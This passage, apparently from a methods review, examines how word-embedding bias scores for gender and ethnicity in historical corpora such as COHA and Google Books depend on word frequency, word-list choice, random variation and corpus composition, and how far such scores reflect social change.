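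To test whether changes in word frequency contribute to the trend, researchers would have to shuffle the words within each decade, as Valentini and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Each decade would keep its ratio of *he* to *she*, which was higher in the 1950s than in the 1990s, but no word would have any real association with another. If the average occupation score still rose from the 1950s to the 1990s, frequency would be producing at least some of the trend.

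No published study appears to have run either control on decade bias scores. The closest is the all-words baseline that Sakai and colleagues computed for Japanese. The missing test would take little computing time. One pass through 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia took Valentini and colleagues about an hour on a desktop computer, and a decade of COHA has about a fiftieth as many words.

Researchers can't simply subtract a shuffled baseline from the real scores, because it probably overstates the distortion from frequency. Frequency is more prominent in vectors trained on shuffled text, which has no other patterns for them to capture.

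### Balancing the words

Researchers can also remove the imbalance before training. The 2023 paper suggests choosing group words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the two groups are equally common. For a study of change over time, it might be enough to delete sentences until the ratio of *he* to *she* is the same in every decade. This would discard some text, and it gets difficult with 20 words per group, since one sentence may contain several of them.

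Garg's minimum count for surnames limits noise but excludes rare names. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) offers a way to keep them. Its method, GloVe-V, estimates the uncertainty in each word's position and uses it to compute an interval around the bias score. The paper demonstrates this with Garg's measure of anti-Asian bias in COHA. The interval shows how noisy a score is but doesn't correct a score that word frequency has systematically shifted.

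### Counting instead of embedding

The most thorough remedy is to do without vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed a score that uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) directly. For a neutral word x, women's words A and men's words B, it is

bias = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Here P(x | A) is the share of words near women's words that are x. The overall frequency of x appears in both PMI terms and cancels in the subtraction. The frequency of the group words does not affect the difference either, because each share is a fraction of that group's own total.

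In Wikipedia, the score for *nurse* is 1.32. Since e^1.32 is about 3.7, *nurse* makes up 3.7 times as large a share of the words near women's words as of those near men's words. No cosine has so plain a meaning. The score also comes with an approximate 95% confidence interval:

bias ± 1.96 × √( 1/f_A + 1/f_B )

where f_A and f_B are the number of times x occurs near each group's words.

Making men's words rarer makes the score less precise but does not move it. Suppose *nurse* accounts for 200 of the one million words near women's words and 150 of the three million near men's words. The shares are 0.0002 and 0.00005, a ratio of 4, with an interval from about 3.2 to 4.9. If two thirds of the men's passages are deleted at random, *nurse* accounts for 50 of the remaining million words near men's words. The ratio is still 4, but the interval widens to between 2.9 and 5.5.

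The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every occurrence as independent, and one article about a nurse may supply dozens of them.

Valentini and colleagues found that the simpler PMI score does about as well as the embeddings on the tests that Caliskan and colleagues had used. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation with women's share of each occupation was 0.71 for SGNS, 0.71 for GloVe and 0.69 for PMI. For first names that both men and women have, the correlations were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. In the shuffled corpora of the 2022 paper, the PMI score had no clear relationship with word frequency, though it leaned slightly towards men at every frequency.

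PMI's main limit is that it counts only words that appear near each other. An embedding can link *nurse* to women through shared neighbours such as *ward* and *apron*, but PMI can do so only when *nurse* and *she* appear within a few words of each other. Phrases such as *male nurse* can therefore skew PMI more, though the result for *nurse* suggests that ordinary pronouns can outweigh them.

The score also needs a lot of text, which is a serious problem for old corpora. If 20 surnames each occur 100 times in a COHA decade of 25 million words, they have 40,000 neighbours between them, counting ten words on either side. An adjective that occurs 500 times in the decade would appear among those neighbours less than once by chance. If it never appears there, the score requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The usual fix is to add a small number to the count, but that number then largely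 determines the score. Longer word lists would help, but PMI could still replace vectors much more easily in a history of gender and occupations than in a history of Asian surnames.

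## How much do word lists and random variation matter?

Two researchers measuring the same bias in the same books can get different scores because they chose different words to represent women or started training from different random numbers. The shaded bands in the 2018 study's charts show the uncertainty in each decade's average, but only the part that comes from the choice of occupations or adjectives. With the other sources of error included, a rise over several decades may still be distinguishable from noise, but a change from one decade to the next may not.

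### Where the lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias, including Garg's, and traced where the lists came from. Seven papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a body of text, six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, and in five the researchers picked words themselves. Some papers used more than one of these methods. Antoniak and Mimno never found the full list for one paper, and for several others they couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment.

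Researchers who reuse a word list also reuse its odd choices. One published list of "unpleasant" words contains *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*, so sympathetic newspaper coverage of poverty among Black Americans could make Black names score as unpleasant. A list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, which makes a link with women almost certain. A list for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a stereotype into the measurement.

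Garg's lists have similar but milder problems. The 28 competence adjectives came mostly from a university website on writing recommendation letters and an online thesaurus, and they include *luminous* and *venerable*. The 76 occupations include *retired*.

### What happens when the list changes

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography do. They used 25 million words of romance reviews and 14 million words of history and biography reviews from Goodreads, each collection no larger than a typical decade of COHA. They trained SGNS vectors on 20 resampled versions of each collection, then measured how close each of six published lists of women's words was to a set of unpleasant words.

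All six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied widely, so the scholar's conclusion about the two genres would depend on the list. One of the six consists of jobs such as *nanny*, *baker* and *socialite*, so its results might be expected to differ. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the Google News vectors, so small collections of text aren't the only cause.

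They also tested how well pairs of published lists separate two groups. For each pair, they drew a line through the embedding from one list to the other, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists ended up. A score of 1 means the lists are as far apart as possible, and 0 means they are mixed together. These results come from vectors trained on 99 million words of Wikipedia:

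| First list | Second list | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Career words | Family words | 0.93 |
| *sister*, *mother*, *aunt* … | *brother*, *father*, *uncle* … | 0.91 |
| *countrywoman*, *sororal*, *witches* … | *countryman*, *fraternal*, *wizards* … | 0.38 |
| Black surnames | White surnames | 0.05 |

The last row supports Garg and colleagues' decision to exclude Black Americans. The third row is more worrying because both lists are about gender, yet they separate women from men poorly.

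Some of the problems described in *Bad Seeds* don't apply to the Garg score. Bolukbasi's method finds a gender direction from matched pairs such as *man* and *woman*, and when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, the single dominant direction disappeared. Garg and colleagues average each group's words before comparing the groups, so the order of the words makes no difference.

### Door and curtain

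Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that the choice of group words can reverse a WEAT result. They tested whether *door* or *curtain* is more male. With *masculine* and *feminine* as the group words, *door* came out more male than *curtain* by 0.021. With *man* and *woman*, *door* came out more female by 0.071. Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

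The p-value is weak evidence when each target list has only one word. WEAT reshuffles the target words between the lists and calculates the share of divisions that score higher than the real one. Two words can be divided in only two ways, the real one and its reverse, so the p-value is either 0 or one half, whatever the words are. Lists of eight words a side allow 12,870 divisions, which makes the result much harder to rig.

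The reversal affects the Garg score too, because its cosine version is a step in computing WEAT. Changing the group words from *man* and *woman* to *masculine* and *feminine* would reverse the order of *door* and *curtain* in a Garg ranking. Averaging 20 words per group makes such reversals less likely, particularly for words with strong associations such as *nurse*. Words near the middle of the ranking are more likely to change order.

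Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement called the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of group words x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

where the vectors keep their original lengths. If the vectors reproduced the corpus's word associations perfectly, this would be a multiple of log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ], the same ratio that the PMI score uses. The choice of pair would then hardly matter, as long as the pairs differed in the same way, as *king* and *queen* do from *man* and *woman*.

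Real vectors fall short of this. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared RIPA scores in SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia with the scores that the text itself implies, where negative means female:

| Word | Implied by the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | +0.162 |
| ballpark | +0.254 | +0.050 |

For 200 randomly chosen words, the average strength of the association hardly changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. SGNS seems to amplify stereotypes in the text, and it can reverse the direction of an individual word's association, as with *architect*. A list full of stereotyped occupations will therefore tend to show a stronger bias than the text contains.

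### A fixed list in a changing language

In historical studies, a word list that suits one decade may not suit another. If researchers keep only words that are common enough in every decade, they lose part of the list, as Garg and colleagues lost 70 of 300 adjectives. If they use whatever words each decade offers, the average can move because the list has changed. Suppose 50 occupations average −0.040, and three new ones that score +0.060 each become common enough to include. The average rises to −0.034 although no word's score has changed.

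Garg and colleagues avoided this in their chart of average occupation scores by using the same occupations throughout. That list is skewed toward older jobs, because they built it from a census variable that sorts every worker into the job categories of 1950. It has *blacksmith*, *shoemaker* and *postmaster* but not *programmer*, so it can't show how writers linked gender with newer kinds of work.

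A word can also stay on the list while its meaning changes. *Operator* is among the ten occupations closest to women in the 1910s but in no later decade, probably because many telephone operators were women and the word later referred more often to other jobs. The adjectives from the 1977 survey include *queer*, which meant "odd" for much of the century. A change in either word's score is therefore weak evidence about attitudes to women.

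Surname lists are the hardest to choose. Garg and colleagues used the surnames that appeared most often in the historical text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* tested this choice on COHA with a much longer list, which drew on 65,000 immigration cases from 1910 to 1940 held by the National Archives in San Francisco. Those cases alone contained more than 1,300 different surnames. The more often a group of Asian surnames appeared in the corpus, the more strongly it was linked with outsider words, so using only the most frequent names exaggerated the bias compared with the full list. The paper attributes this to many of the most common names belonging to historical figures such as Mao.

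### Training on the same text again

Even with fixed word lists, a score depends on the particular documents and training run used. SGNS training is partly random, so a second run on the same text gives slightly different distances. Which documents are included is also partly due to chance, since COHA contains only some of the books and newspapers of each decade.

The document bootstrap measures how much a score depends on particular documents. Researchers draw documents at random from the corpus until the sample has as many documents as the corpus, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. They train a new embedding on the sample, compute the score and repeat the process many times. A wider spread of scores indicates greater dependence on particular documents. Antoniak and Mimno used this approach in 2018 to study how stable the similarities between words are.

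GloVe-V, the method from *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, is cheaper and measures something else: how precisely the counts in a given corpus determine each word's position. Like SGNS, GloVe gives every word a second vector for its role as a neighbour. GloVe-V treats the neighbour vectors as fixed once training ends. Finding a word's own vector then becomes an ordinary regression, in which the data are the logarithms of the word's counts with each neighbour and the coefficients are the numbers in its vector. The uncertainty in those numbers is

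Cov(wᵢ) = σᵢ² × [ sum over j of f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ ]⁻¹

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word i occurs near word j, vⱼ is the neighbour vector of word j, and f is GloVe's weight, which grows with the count until the count reaches 100. The factor σᵢ² measures how badly word i's vector reproduces its counts. Each additional neighbour enlarges the sum in brackets, which reduces the uncertainty, so the position of *she* is well determined, unlike that of *rigs*.

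The method requires a word to have more distinct neighbours than there are numbers in its vector. In the *New York Times* collection, only 36% of words meet this condition when vectors have 300 numbers, compared with 96% when they have 50.

### Comparisons that stop being significant

The paper applied GloVe-V to the whole of COHA from 1900 to 1999. Several conclusions that seemed clear without intervals turned out to be uncertain:

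- *Surgeon* and *dentist* are both among the healthcare occupations closest to *doctor*, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Neither the order of the top three occupations nor that of the next seven is reliable.
- In WEAT tests, the link between gender and the contrast of career with family had a larger effect size than the links with mathematics or science and the arts. The difference was significant for mathematics (p < 0.001) but not for science (p = 0.11).
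- With a separate embedding for each decade, the link between Asian surnames and outsider words showed no significant trend.

The last result bears on the 2018 study, whose chart shows outsider words moving away from Asian surnames. It appears only in a footnote, which gives no figures and recommends testing the trends in Garg's study for significance. The result doesn't refute the trend, because the test used GloVe where Garg and colleagues used SGNS, and wide intervals could easily obscure a real but gradual change. But until someone publishes intervals for the SGNS scores, the decline in hostile descriptions of Asian people is less certain than the chart suggests.

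Similar intervals for SGNS are hard to produce. The paper's attempt to train SGNS vectors with built-in uncertainty on COHA failed, partly because the estimates for rare words barely moved from their starting values. A simpler check, which compared SGNS vectors with the word associations they are meant to reproduce, showed much larger errors for Garg's Asian surnames than for the White ones.

GloVe-V and the document bootstrap can give different estimates of uncertainty. The GloVe-V paper compared them on 1,600 random pairs of words, using 100 embeddings trained on resampled versions of COHA for the bootstrap. A rare word that many documents use in the same way looks stable in the bootstrap because every resample gives similar counts, even though those counts are too small to determine its position precisely. A word that is common in only a few documents looks unstable because many resamples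 leave out most of those documents. GloVe-V does not account for the choice of documents, the training settings or errors in the neighbour vectors, and neither method accounts for the choice of words.

### What the shaded bands cover

Garg and colleagues computed their bands by resampling the neutral words. For the occupation chart, the program draws occupations at random from the list, averages their scores and repeats this many times. The band shows the standard error, or typical error, of the average. Even if the choice of occupations were the only source of error, a band of one standard error on either side would contain the true value only about two times in three.

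Resampling the occupations shows how the average might differ with another selection of similar occupations. It doesn't capture variation from the documents, the training run or the group words, which stay the same in every resample.

The bands are also poorly suited to judging change between decades. Most of their width comes from lasting differences between occupations, such as the gap between *nurse* and *engineer*, which largely cancel when the same occupations are compared over time. The bands omit other variation that could matter a lot for that comparison.

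The omitted errors could matter when comparing decades. In Garg and colleagues' regression with a term for each decade, the 1970s term is 0.0134 higher than the 1960s term, the largest change between neighbouring decades. Each term has a standard error of about 0.003, which, like the bands, comes from the scatter among occupations. For a difference between two independent estimates, the squared errors add, so the change has a standard error of √(0.003² + 0.003²) = 0.0042.

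Suppose that the documents, the training run and the group words together contribute a further error of 0.006 to each decade. The total error per decade is then √(0.003² + 0.006²) = 0.0067.

| Errors counted | Error per decade | Error of the step | 95% interval for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of occupations | 0.003 | 0.0042 | 0.005 to 0.022 |
| All sources | 0.0067 | 0.0095 | −0.005 to 0.032 |

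The first interval excludes zero and the second does not, so the step from the 1960s to the 1970s could be noise.

The figure of 0.006 is invented because nobody has measured the error, but errors of about this size are plausible. Between the 1920s and the 1930s, the decade term rises by 0.0115 in the SGNS vectors but by only 0.0023 in the SVD vectors, although both come from the same text. The calculation also treats errors in different decades as independent, but decades may share some errors because Garg and colleagues used the same group words throughout, and Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's SGNS training from the previous decade's vectors. Any errors that two decades share would cancel in the difference between them, making that difference more certain.

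The evidence for the longer trend is stronger. Between the 1950s and the 1990s the term rises by 0.023, which is outside the noise even with the larger error (0.004 to 0.041). The SVD vectors show almost the same rise, 0.024, so one unusual SGNS run is unlikely to explain it. Measured from the 1930s, though, the SGNS rise is only 0.008, well within the noise.

### Garg and colleagues' own checks

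Garg and colleagues said that they had not tuned the word lists or the embeddings, but had chosen the largest and most general ones available. This is a reasonable defence against the suspicion that they picked words to get a result, as one could with *door* and *curtain*. They also repeated the census comparison using only professional occupations, used two lists of adjectives, and tried other embeddings and the SVD method.

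These checks are useful but narrow. The 34 professional occupations are a subset of the original 76, not an alternative list. One adjective list was used for the comparison with surveys and the other for the historical analysis, so agreement between them was never tested. None of the checks on word lists replaced the words for women and men. The SVD vectors are the best check because they show which results hold under a different training method. But both sets of vectors come from the same documents, so any chance feature of the text would affect both.

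### Better checks

Each source of error needs its own check:

| Source of error | Check | In the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Resample the list or use another | Resampled, and repeated for professional occupations |
| Group words | Use several lists, or drop one word at a time | Not reported |
| Documents | Document bootstrap | Not reported |
| Random start | Train again with new random numbers | Not reported |
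| Training method | Use a second method on the same text | SVD |
| Sparse counts | GloVe-V intervals | Minimum count for surnames |

Dropping one word at a time takes the least computation of these checks, because it requires no new training. It would reveal a result that depends on a single word, such as *she* or *castro*. *Based on billions of words on the internet, PEOPLE = MEN*, which compares words for people in general with words for women and men, drops each word on its lists in turn. It also uses permutation tests, which shuffle the words to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

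Researchers can also let a program look for associations instead of choosing every word list themselves. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an algorithm that takes an embedding and a list of target words, such as names, and generates association tests. It limits the share of reported associations that are likely to be flukes. Generating tests automatically reduces the risk that researchers find only the stereotypes they had in mind. But someone still has to supply the target words, and tracking a particular stereotype over time requires a test designed for it.

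Retraining takes more computing time but is feasible for a corpus of COHA's size. Each of the 100 bootstrap embeddings for the whole century took about 40 minutes on a machine with 48 processor cores, for a total of under three days. The Kenyan newspaper study trained word2vec vectors on the same articles as its main GloVe vectors, and also trained separate GloVe vectors for single years, to check that the results were consistent.

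The main obstacle to measuring random variation is access to text. HistWords supplies one set of vectors per decade for each method, so researchers who rely on it have no repeated runs to compare. The problem is worse for Google Books because Google publishes counts of short phrases rather than whole books. Researchers can retrain on those counts but can't resample the books.

With the texts available, a single procedure could cover most of the errors in a change between two decades:

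1. Resample the documents within each decade and train both embeddings from new random numbers.
2. Draw a new selection of group words and neutral words, and use the same selection for both decades.
3. Compute the change in the average score.
4. Repeat this 100 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the changes.

Using the same words for both decades lets their lasting differences cancel, which the shaded bands don't allow.

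Publishing the full lists takes almost no effort. Antoniak and Mimno also ask researchers to explain their choices and to label which list belongs to which experiment. Garg and colleagues published their lists in an appendix and with their code, so readers can find the errors in them.

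## When the text changes, has society changed?

A bias score describes which words kept company in one collection of text. To get from there to a claim about American society, a historian has to make four inferences, each of which relies on the one before:

1. The score moved, so the associations in the corpus moved.
2. The corpus moved, so what writers published in general moved.
3. Published writing moved, so what people believed moved.
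4. Beliefs moved because of a particular event, such as the women's movement.

Word frequency, word lists and random variation can all make the first inference wrong. Even if it holds, someone who is 80% sure of each of the other three, given the earlier ones, should be only about 51% sure of the last (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Many studies don't need all four inferences. Müller and colleagues, for example, asked how newspapers portray minorities, which is a question only about published writing.

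### When the mix of books changes

Several studies that go back to 1800, including those by Jones and by Charlesworth, use vectors trained on Google Books. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, describe the collection as in effect a library because it holds one copy of each book. A novel with a million readers counts no more than one with fifty, so a prolific author can shift the data without a large readership. For example, Lanny Budd, a character in eleven novels by Upton Sinclair, is mentioned more often than Hitler in Google's fiction data.

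The library's holdings also change. Pechenick and colleagues compared word frequencies in different decades between 1800 and 2000 and ranked words by how much each one contributed to the difference. For a word with frequency p in one decade and q in the other, and with m as the average of the two, the contribution is

−m log m + ½ (p log p + q log q)

"Characterizing the Google Books Corpus" measures how much each word or phrase contributes to the difference between decades. The contribution is zero if the frequency stays the same. If two words both double in frequency, a word that is a hundred times as common contributes a hundred times as much. Phrases typical of academic articles stood out, because scientific writing took up a growing share of the corpus throughout the twentieth century. Scholars cite sources by year, for instance, so a researcher who counts mentions of years could mistake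 more citations for a growing preoccupation with time. Among the English data sets, only the second version of the fiction set was not heavily influenced by professional writing.

That study counted words and did not compute bias scores, but a change in the mix of texts can change a bias score too. Suppose a corpus contains only novels and newspapers, and 40% of the gendered pronouns near occupation words are female in the novels, compared with 10% in the newspapers. If each supplies half of these pronouns, the overall figure is 25%. If novels come to supply three quarters, it rises to 32.5%, even though no novelist or journalist has changed how they write.

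Technical prose could have a subtler effect, since it seldom uses *he* or *she*. It would not change Valentini and colleagues' PMI score, because text without group words adds nothing to either count. But a word vector draws on all of a word's contexts. As physics papers increase in number, passages about people will make up a smaller share of the contexts for *physics*, and its vector may become more equally distant from women's and men's words. This could explain some of the narrowing that Jones and colleagues found for science. Comparing the HistWords vectors for fiction with those for all genres would be an easy check.

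### A surge in distorted thinking

The sharpest dispute over the mix of books concerns mental health. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues tracked short phrases that they took as markers of distorted thinking, such as "everyone thinks", and found that they had become much more common in English, Spanish and German books since about 1980. If the phrases do measure distorted thinking, people today think in more distorted ways than they did during the Great Depression or the world wars.

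*Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021) attributes the apparent surge to changes in the corpus. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, explains how the corpus changed. Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers. Around 2000 the mix changed dramatically and the share of fiction rose. Novels have characters who talk about their feelings, unlike legal treatises. Publishers also sell many reprints of old books, and Schmidt noticed a spike in *thou* and *thy* around 2016.

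In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), Bollen and colleagues report that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. They calculate that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, far less than the observed rise. When they subtracted the fiction counts from the English data, the surge hardly changed.

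This answers the objection about fiction well, since by Bollen and colleagues' figures even a corpus made up entirely of novels would contain only 43% more of the distorted phrases. But removing fiction doesn't rule out other changes in the collection, such as a growing share of memoirs or self-help books. Bollen and colleagues also relied on a null model, a set of randomly chosen phrases whose frequency stayed flat. This is a weak control because most random phrases are not especially conversational, so a shift towards conversational books would make the distorted phrases more frequent and leave the random ones flat. A better control would be phrases that are equally typical of conversation but have nothing to do with depression. Without it, the surge could reflect a change in people's thinking or in the kinds of book that Google collected.

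The decade vectors in HistWords end in 1999, so they avoid the break around 2000, but any extension with newer Google data will include it.

Checking a trend in a second corpus helps more than arguing further about the first. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, quoted in Slate (2015), thinks Google Books has some use for studying culture but says "you'd need more than one corpus for that". Scheffer and colleagues used more than one in *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (2021), which tracked the 5,000 most common words. In Google Books, words connected with reasoning became more common after 1850 and less common in recent decades, while words connected with intuition did the opposite. The same trends appeared in the *New York Times*, and in both fiction and the rest of the books. A change in Google's purchasing or scanning could not easily produce that agreement.

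### What genre balancing fixes

Garg's decade vectors come from COHA, which keeps its mix of genres roughly constant. This rules out a large shift from newspapers to novels, as in the invented example, or a large influx of scientific papers. Changes in genre therefore affect the 2018 study less than they affect studies that use Google Books.

Balancing controls only the categories that the compilers chose. Fiction can stay at about half of every decade's text while the novels change from family sagas to crime stories, or while the share written by women rises. Newspapers can keep their share while the titles sampled change. With roughly 25 million words a decade, a few long books can also affect the vector of a rare word. Researchers who train new vectors on the current version of the corpus should also check whether their results change when they leave out its film and television scripts.

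Keeping each genre's share of the text constant helps a historian who asks whether the same kinds of writing changed. It helps less with whether Americans encountered different portrayals, because the proportions of time they spent on novels, magazines and newspapers varied over the century, and much of what they took in after 1950 came from television. A researcher with access to the texts could compute a separate score for each genre. The mix would matter little if the scores for fiction and newspapers moved together, but if they moved apart, the average would not describe either genre.

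### How *stupid* became a man's word

Even if published writing did change, it may not have changed in the way the score suggests. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study by Rodman, who trained vectors on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with *equality* in the headline. The vectors for *social* and *equality* moved apart between 1855 and 1955, then moved together again until 2016. In the early articles, *social equality* was a euphemism in writing about racial segregation. In the later ones, the two words appeared together in discussions of economics and social justice. Matching scores from the 1850s and 2016 could therefore reflect almost unrelated uses of the words.

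A harder case involves words for intelligence. Boutyline, Arseniev-Koehler and Cornell (2023), in *School, Studying, and Smarts*, asked what happened to stereotypes about education as American women caught up with men in schooling and then overtook them. They used 200 million words of COHA, from 1930 to 2009. According to Morikawa (2025), in *学校，勉強，知性*, a summary in a Japanese journal of labour research, they divided the text into 13 overlapping windows of 20 years, each starting five years after the last, and trained an embedding on each window. They subtracted the vector for men from the vector for women to get a gender direction, and then took the cosine between that direction and each word. Averaging over six groups of words gave these results:

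| Words about | Examples | Around 1940 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | school, class, education | Neutral | Female by 1955 |
| Studying | study | Neutral | Female by 1975 |
| Social skills | cooperation | Female | Female throughout |
| Problem behaviour | aggressive behaviour | Male | Male throughout |
| Intelligence | genius, smart | Slightly female | Moving towards men from 1955, clearly male from 1990 |
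| Unintelligence | foolish | Female | Male by about 1990 |

Boutyline and colleagues argue that people reinterpreted women's success in a way that preserved the old hierarchy. Girls now did better at school, but writers came to associate school with effort and men with talent, which people tend to value more. The researchers found that the trends for studying and for intelligence were almost perfect mirror images, and they take this as a sign that the two are related.

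The mirror image is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems. Any two smooth trends in opposite directions will look like mirror images, even if they are unrelated. Neighbouring 20-year windows also share 15 years of text, and 80 years of text contain only four windows that do not overlap.

The last row of the table also fits the argument badly. Words for stupidity moved towards men along with words for intelligence, which is odd if the cause was writers crediting men with talent. Morikawa thinks the topic of intelligence, whether someone has it or lacks it, became associated with men.

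Zhu (2025), in *Explaining Gendered Language Through Embedding Approximation*, a master's-level thesis at the University of Chicago, offers a simpler explanation for the words about stupidity. American writing may have become harsher. Suppose *stupid* once appeared mostly in mild scolding and later mostly in angry quarrels, among curses and threats. If quarrels in print more often involve men, the vector for *stupid* will move towards men's words, even though hardly any of the sentences judge men's intelligence. Zhu used the à la carte method to examine individual sentences and context words instead of relying on one score for a whole period. Zhu accepts that the gender direction reliably measures which words go together but objects to treating each association as a stereotype.

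Zhu presents the tone explanation only as a possibility, and other researchers can't yet check the evidence because the university will not release the full thesis until July 2027. One way to test the idea is to score harsh words that have no connection with intelligence, such as *filthy* or *rotten*. If they moved towards men as fast as *stupid* did, tone is the likely cause. Another way is to measure tone directly, as Baes and colleagues do for terms such as *mental illness*. They take the words within five places on either side of the term and look them up in a list of 13,915 words that Americans have rated for how agitated or calm they feel when reading them. In general American text, the list covered only about half of the words near *mental illness*, and there were too few examples of the term before 1990 to use. *Stupid* and *foolish* are much more common, so they should be easier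 to study.

The most direct test is for people to read a few hundred sentences from each period and note whom the word describes and whether the writer is judging that person's mind. None of this would explain why *genius* moved so far towards men, since it is not a harsh word. The claim about intelligence could therefore be right even if the one about stupidity is wrong.

That claim has other problems, though. Garg and colleagues, who also used COHA, found that competence adjectives such as *intelligent* and *logical* moved towards women between the 1960s and the 1990s, while Boutyline and colleagues found that words such as *smart* moved towards men over the same years. The two studies used different word lists and different formulas. Garg's distances can shift when one gender's words become more tightly clustered, which should not affect Boutyline's measure, a cosine with a gender direction.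 Scoring both lists with both formulas would show which difference explains the conflicting results.

The World Economic Forum's *The more competent sex* (2019) reports that by the end of the 1946–2018 polls that Bhatia and Bhatia review, Americans no longer considered women less competent than men on average. According to *Gender and Media Representations*, a review of research on stereotypes in the media, women's perceived intelligence has overtaken men's. Poll respondents may give the answer that seems polite, and someone can think women intelligent while picturing a genius as a man. Still, a historian with only the word vectors from Boutyline's study would probably have guessed the poll results wrong.

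### Facts or attitudes?

A score that follows women's share of jobs may simply reflect employment. Garg and colleagues validate their scores against the census, which they call "an objective metric of social changes", and then treat the same scores as a measure of stereotypes. The scores could reflect both employment and stereotypes, but the more closely they match the census, the less prejudice is needed to explain them.

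Durrheim and colleagues go further and describe the census figures as an index of real-world gender discrimination. Discrimination certainly kept women out of many occupations, but the share of women in a job also depends on schooling, family circumstances and people's choices, so it can change while discrimination stays the same.

Looking at individual sentences helps separate facts from attitudes. "Nurse Mary Jones said she was tired" records a fact about one nurse, while "A nurse should keep her uniform clean" assumes that nurses are women. An embedding treats the two pronouns alike, but a researcher could score sentences about named people separately from general statements. If the association between nurses and women weakened only in sentences about named people, the workforce may have changed while the assumption survived. If it weakened in general statements, writers had stopped assuming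 that nurses were women.

Employment alone can't explain why occupations split evenly between men and women leaned towards men in every decade, which Garg and colleagues call "a consistent additional bias against women". The lean could reflect an attitude, or it could arise because books and newspapers mainly cover prominent people, who in most occupations remained mostly men for longer than the workforce did. Comparing the scores with the share of women among the people mentioned in the texts, rather than among all workers, would help to separate these explanations.

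The difficulty is worse for adjectives, because no census counts how many people are *passive* or *charming*. Surveys could substitute, but very few exist for the early decades. Garg and colleagues concede that this makes it "challenging to directly confirm our findings on adjectives". The earliest survey they used dates from 1933, so their descriptions of the 1910s and 1920s rest on the text alone.

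### Whose beliefs?

Published text depends on an author who writes it, a publisher who decides whether to print it, and readers who buy it or ignore it. Any of them could change while the others stay the same. A publisher who tells authors to stop using *he* for people in general will alter the text without necessarily changing anybody's mind.

Authors are an unusual group. In the blog post *Predicting publication year and generational language shift*, Schmidt (2011) found that writers tend to keep the vocabulary of their youth. An eighty-year-old in 1880 used a word like *outside* much as a forty-year-old had in 1840. In another post, on authors' ages, Schmidt describes two models of language change. In one, everybody's vocabulary drifts from year to year. In the other, a person's vocabulary is largely fixed at a certain age, and language changes because younger writers replace older ones.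 The median age of authors in the nineteenth-century United States stayed close to 49.

Stereotypes may not behave like vocabulary, but if they do, and people keep the associations they form when young, bias scores would be slow to reflect changes in society. Suppose people form their associations by 25 and publish at 49. Books would then lag 24 years behind the attitudes of young adults, and a movement that changed young people's minds in 1970 would show up in books around 1994. Scores could also fall as younger writers replace older ones, even if no living writer had changed their mind. Researchers who know writers' birth dates can check whether individuals changed by following the same writers through their careers.

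Readers are the hardest group to learn about from a collection of texts. Simon DeDeo, who reviewed the study of rationality words and replicated its results, warns in an article from the Santa Fe Institute that Google Books is "weighted by book, not by how frequently individual books are read". He also calls it a proprietary database whose exact contents no outsider has seen. In his published commentary, DeDeo describes the hope behind such research as going "from text to thought". To support a claim about what most people thought, it would be better to weight each book by its sales or library loans than by its word count.

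### Do embeddings measure a culture?

Some sociologists argue that the associations in text belong to a shared culture, so asking whose beliefs they represent is misplaced. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) make this case most fully in *The Geometry of Culture*. They trained word vectors on millions of twentieth-century books and defined directions by subtracting the vectors of opposed words, such as *rich* minus *poor*. *Banker* falls near the rich end and *nanny* near the poor end, even though no single writer has to state that bankers are rich. These positions summarize a huge number of small word choices. When the researchers compared them with surveys, they found that the positions reflected widely shared associations.

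"The Geometry of Culture" traced seven directions in the embedding space through the twentieth century, among them affluence, education, cultivation and morality. The words that marked high or low class kept changing, but the relationships between the directions stayed largely stable. The exception was education, which became closely tied to affluence independently of its link with cultivated taste.

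They also argue that the alternatives have limits. Text is often the richest record a group leaves, and researchers can no longer survey people who wrote in 1910. Close reading depends on the reader's skill, and two people who code the same passages for a subtle theme often disagree. Embeddings can cover more books than anyone could read, and another researcher can repeat the calculation. These points are true, but repeating a flawed calculation can produce the same wrong answer.

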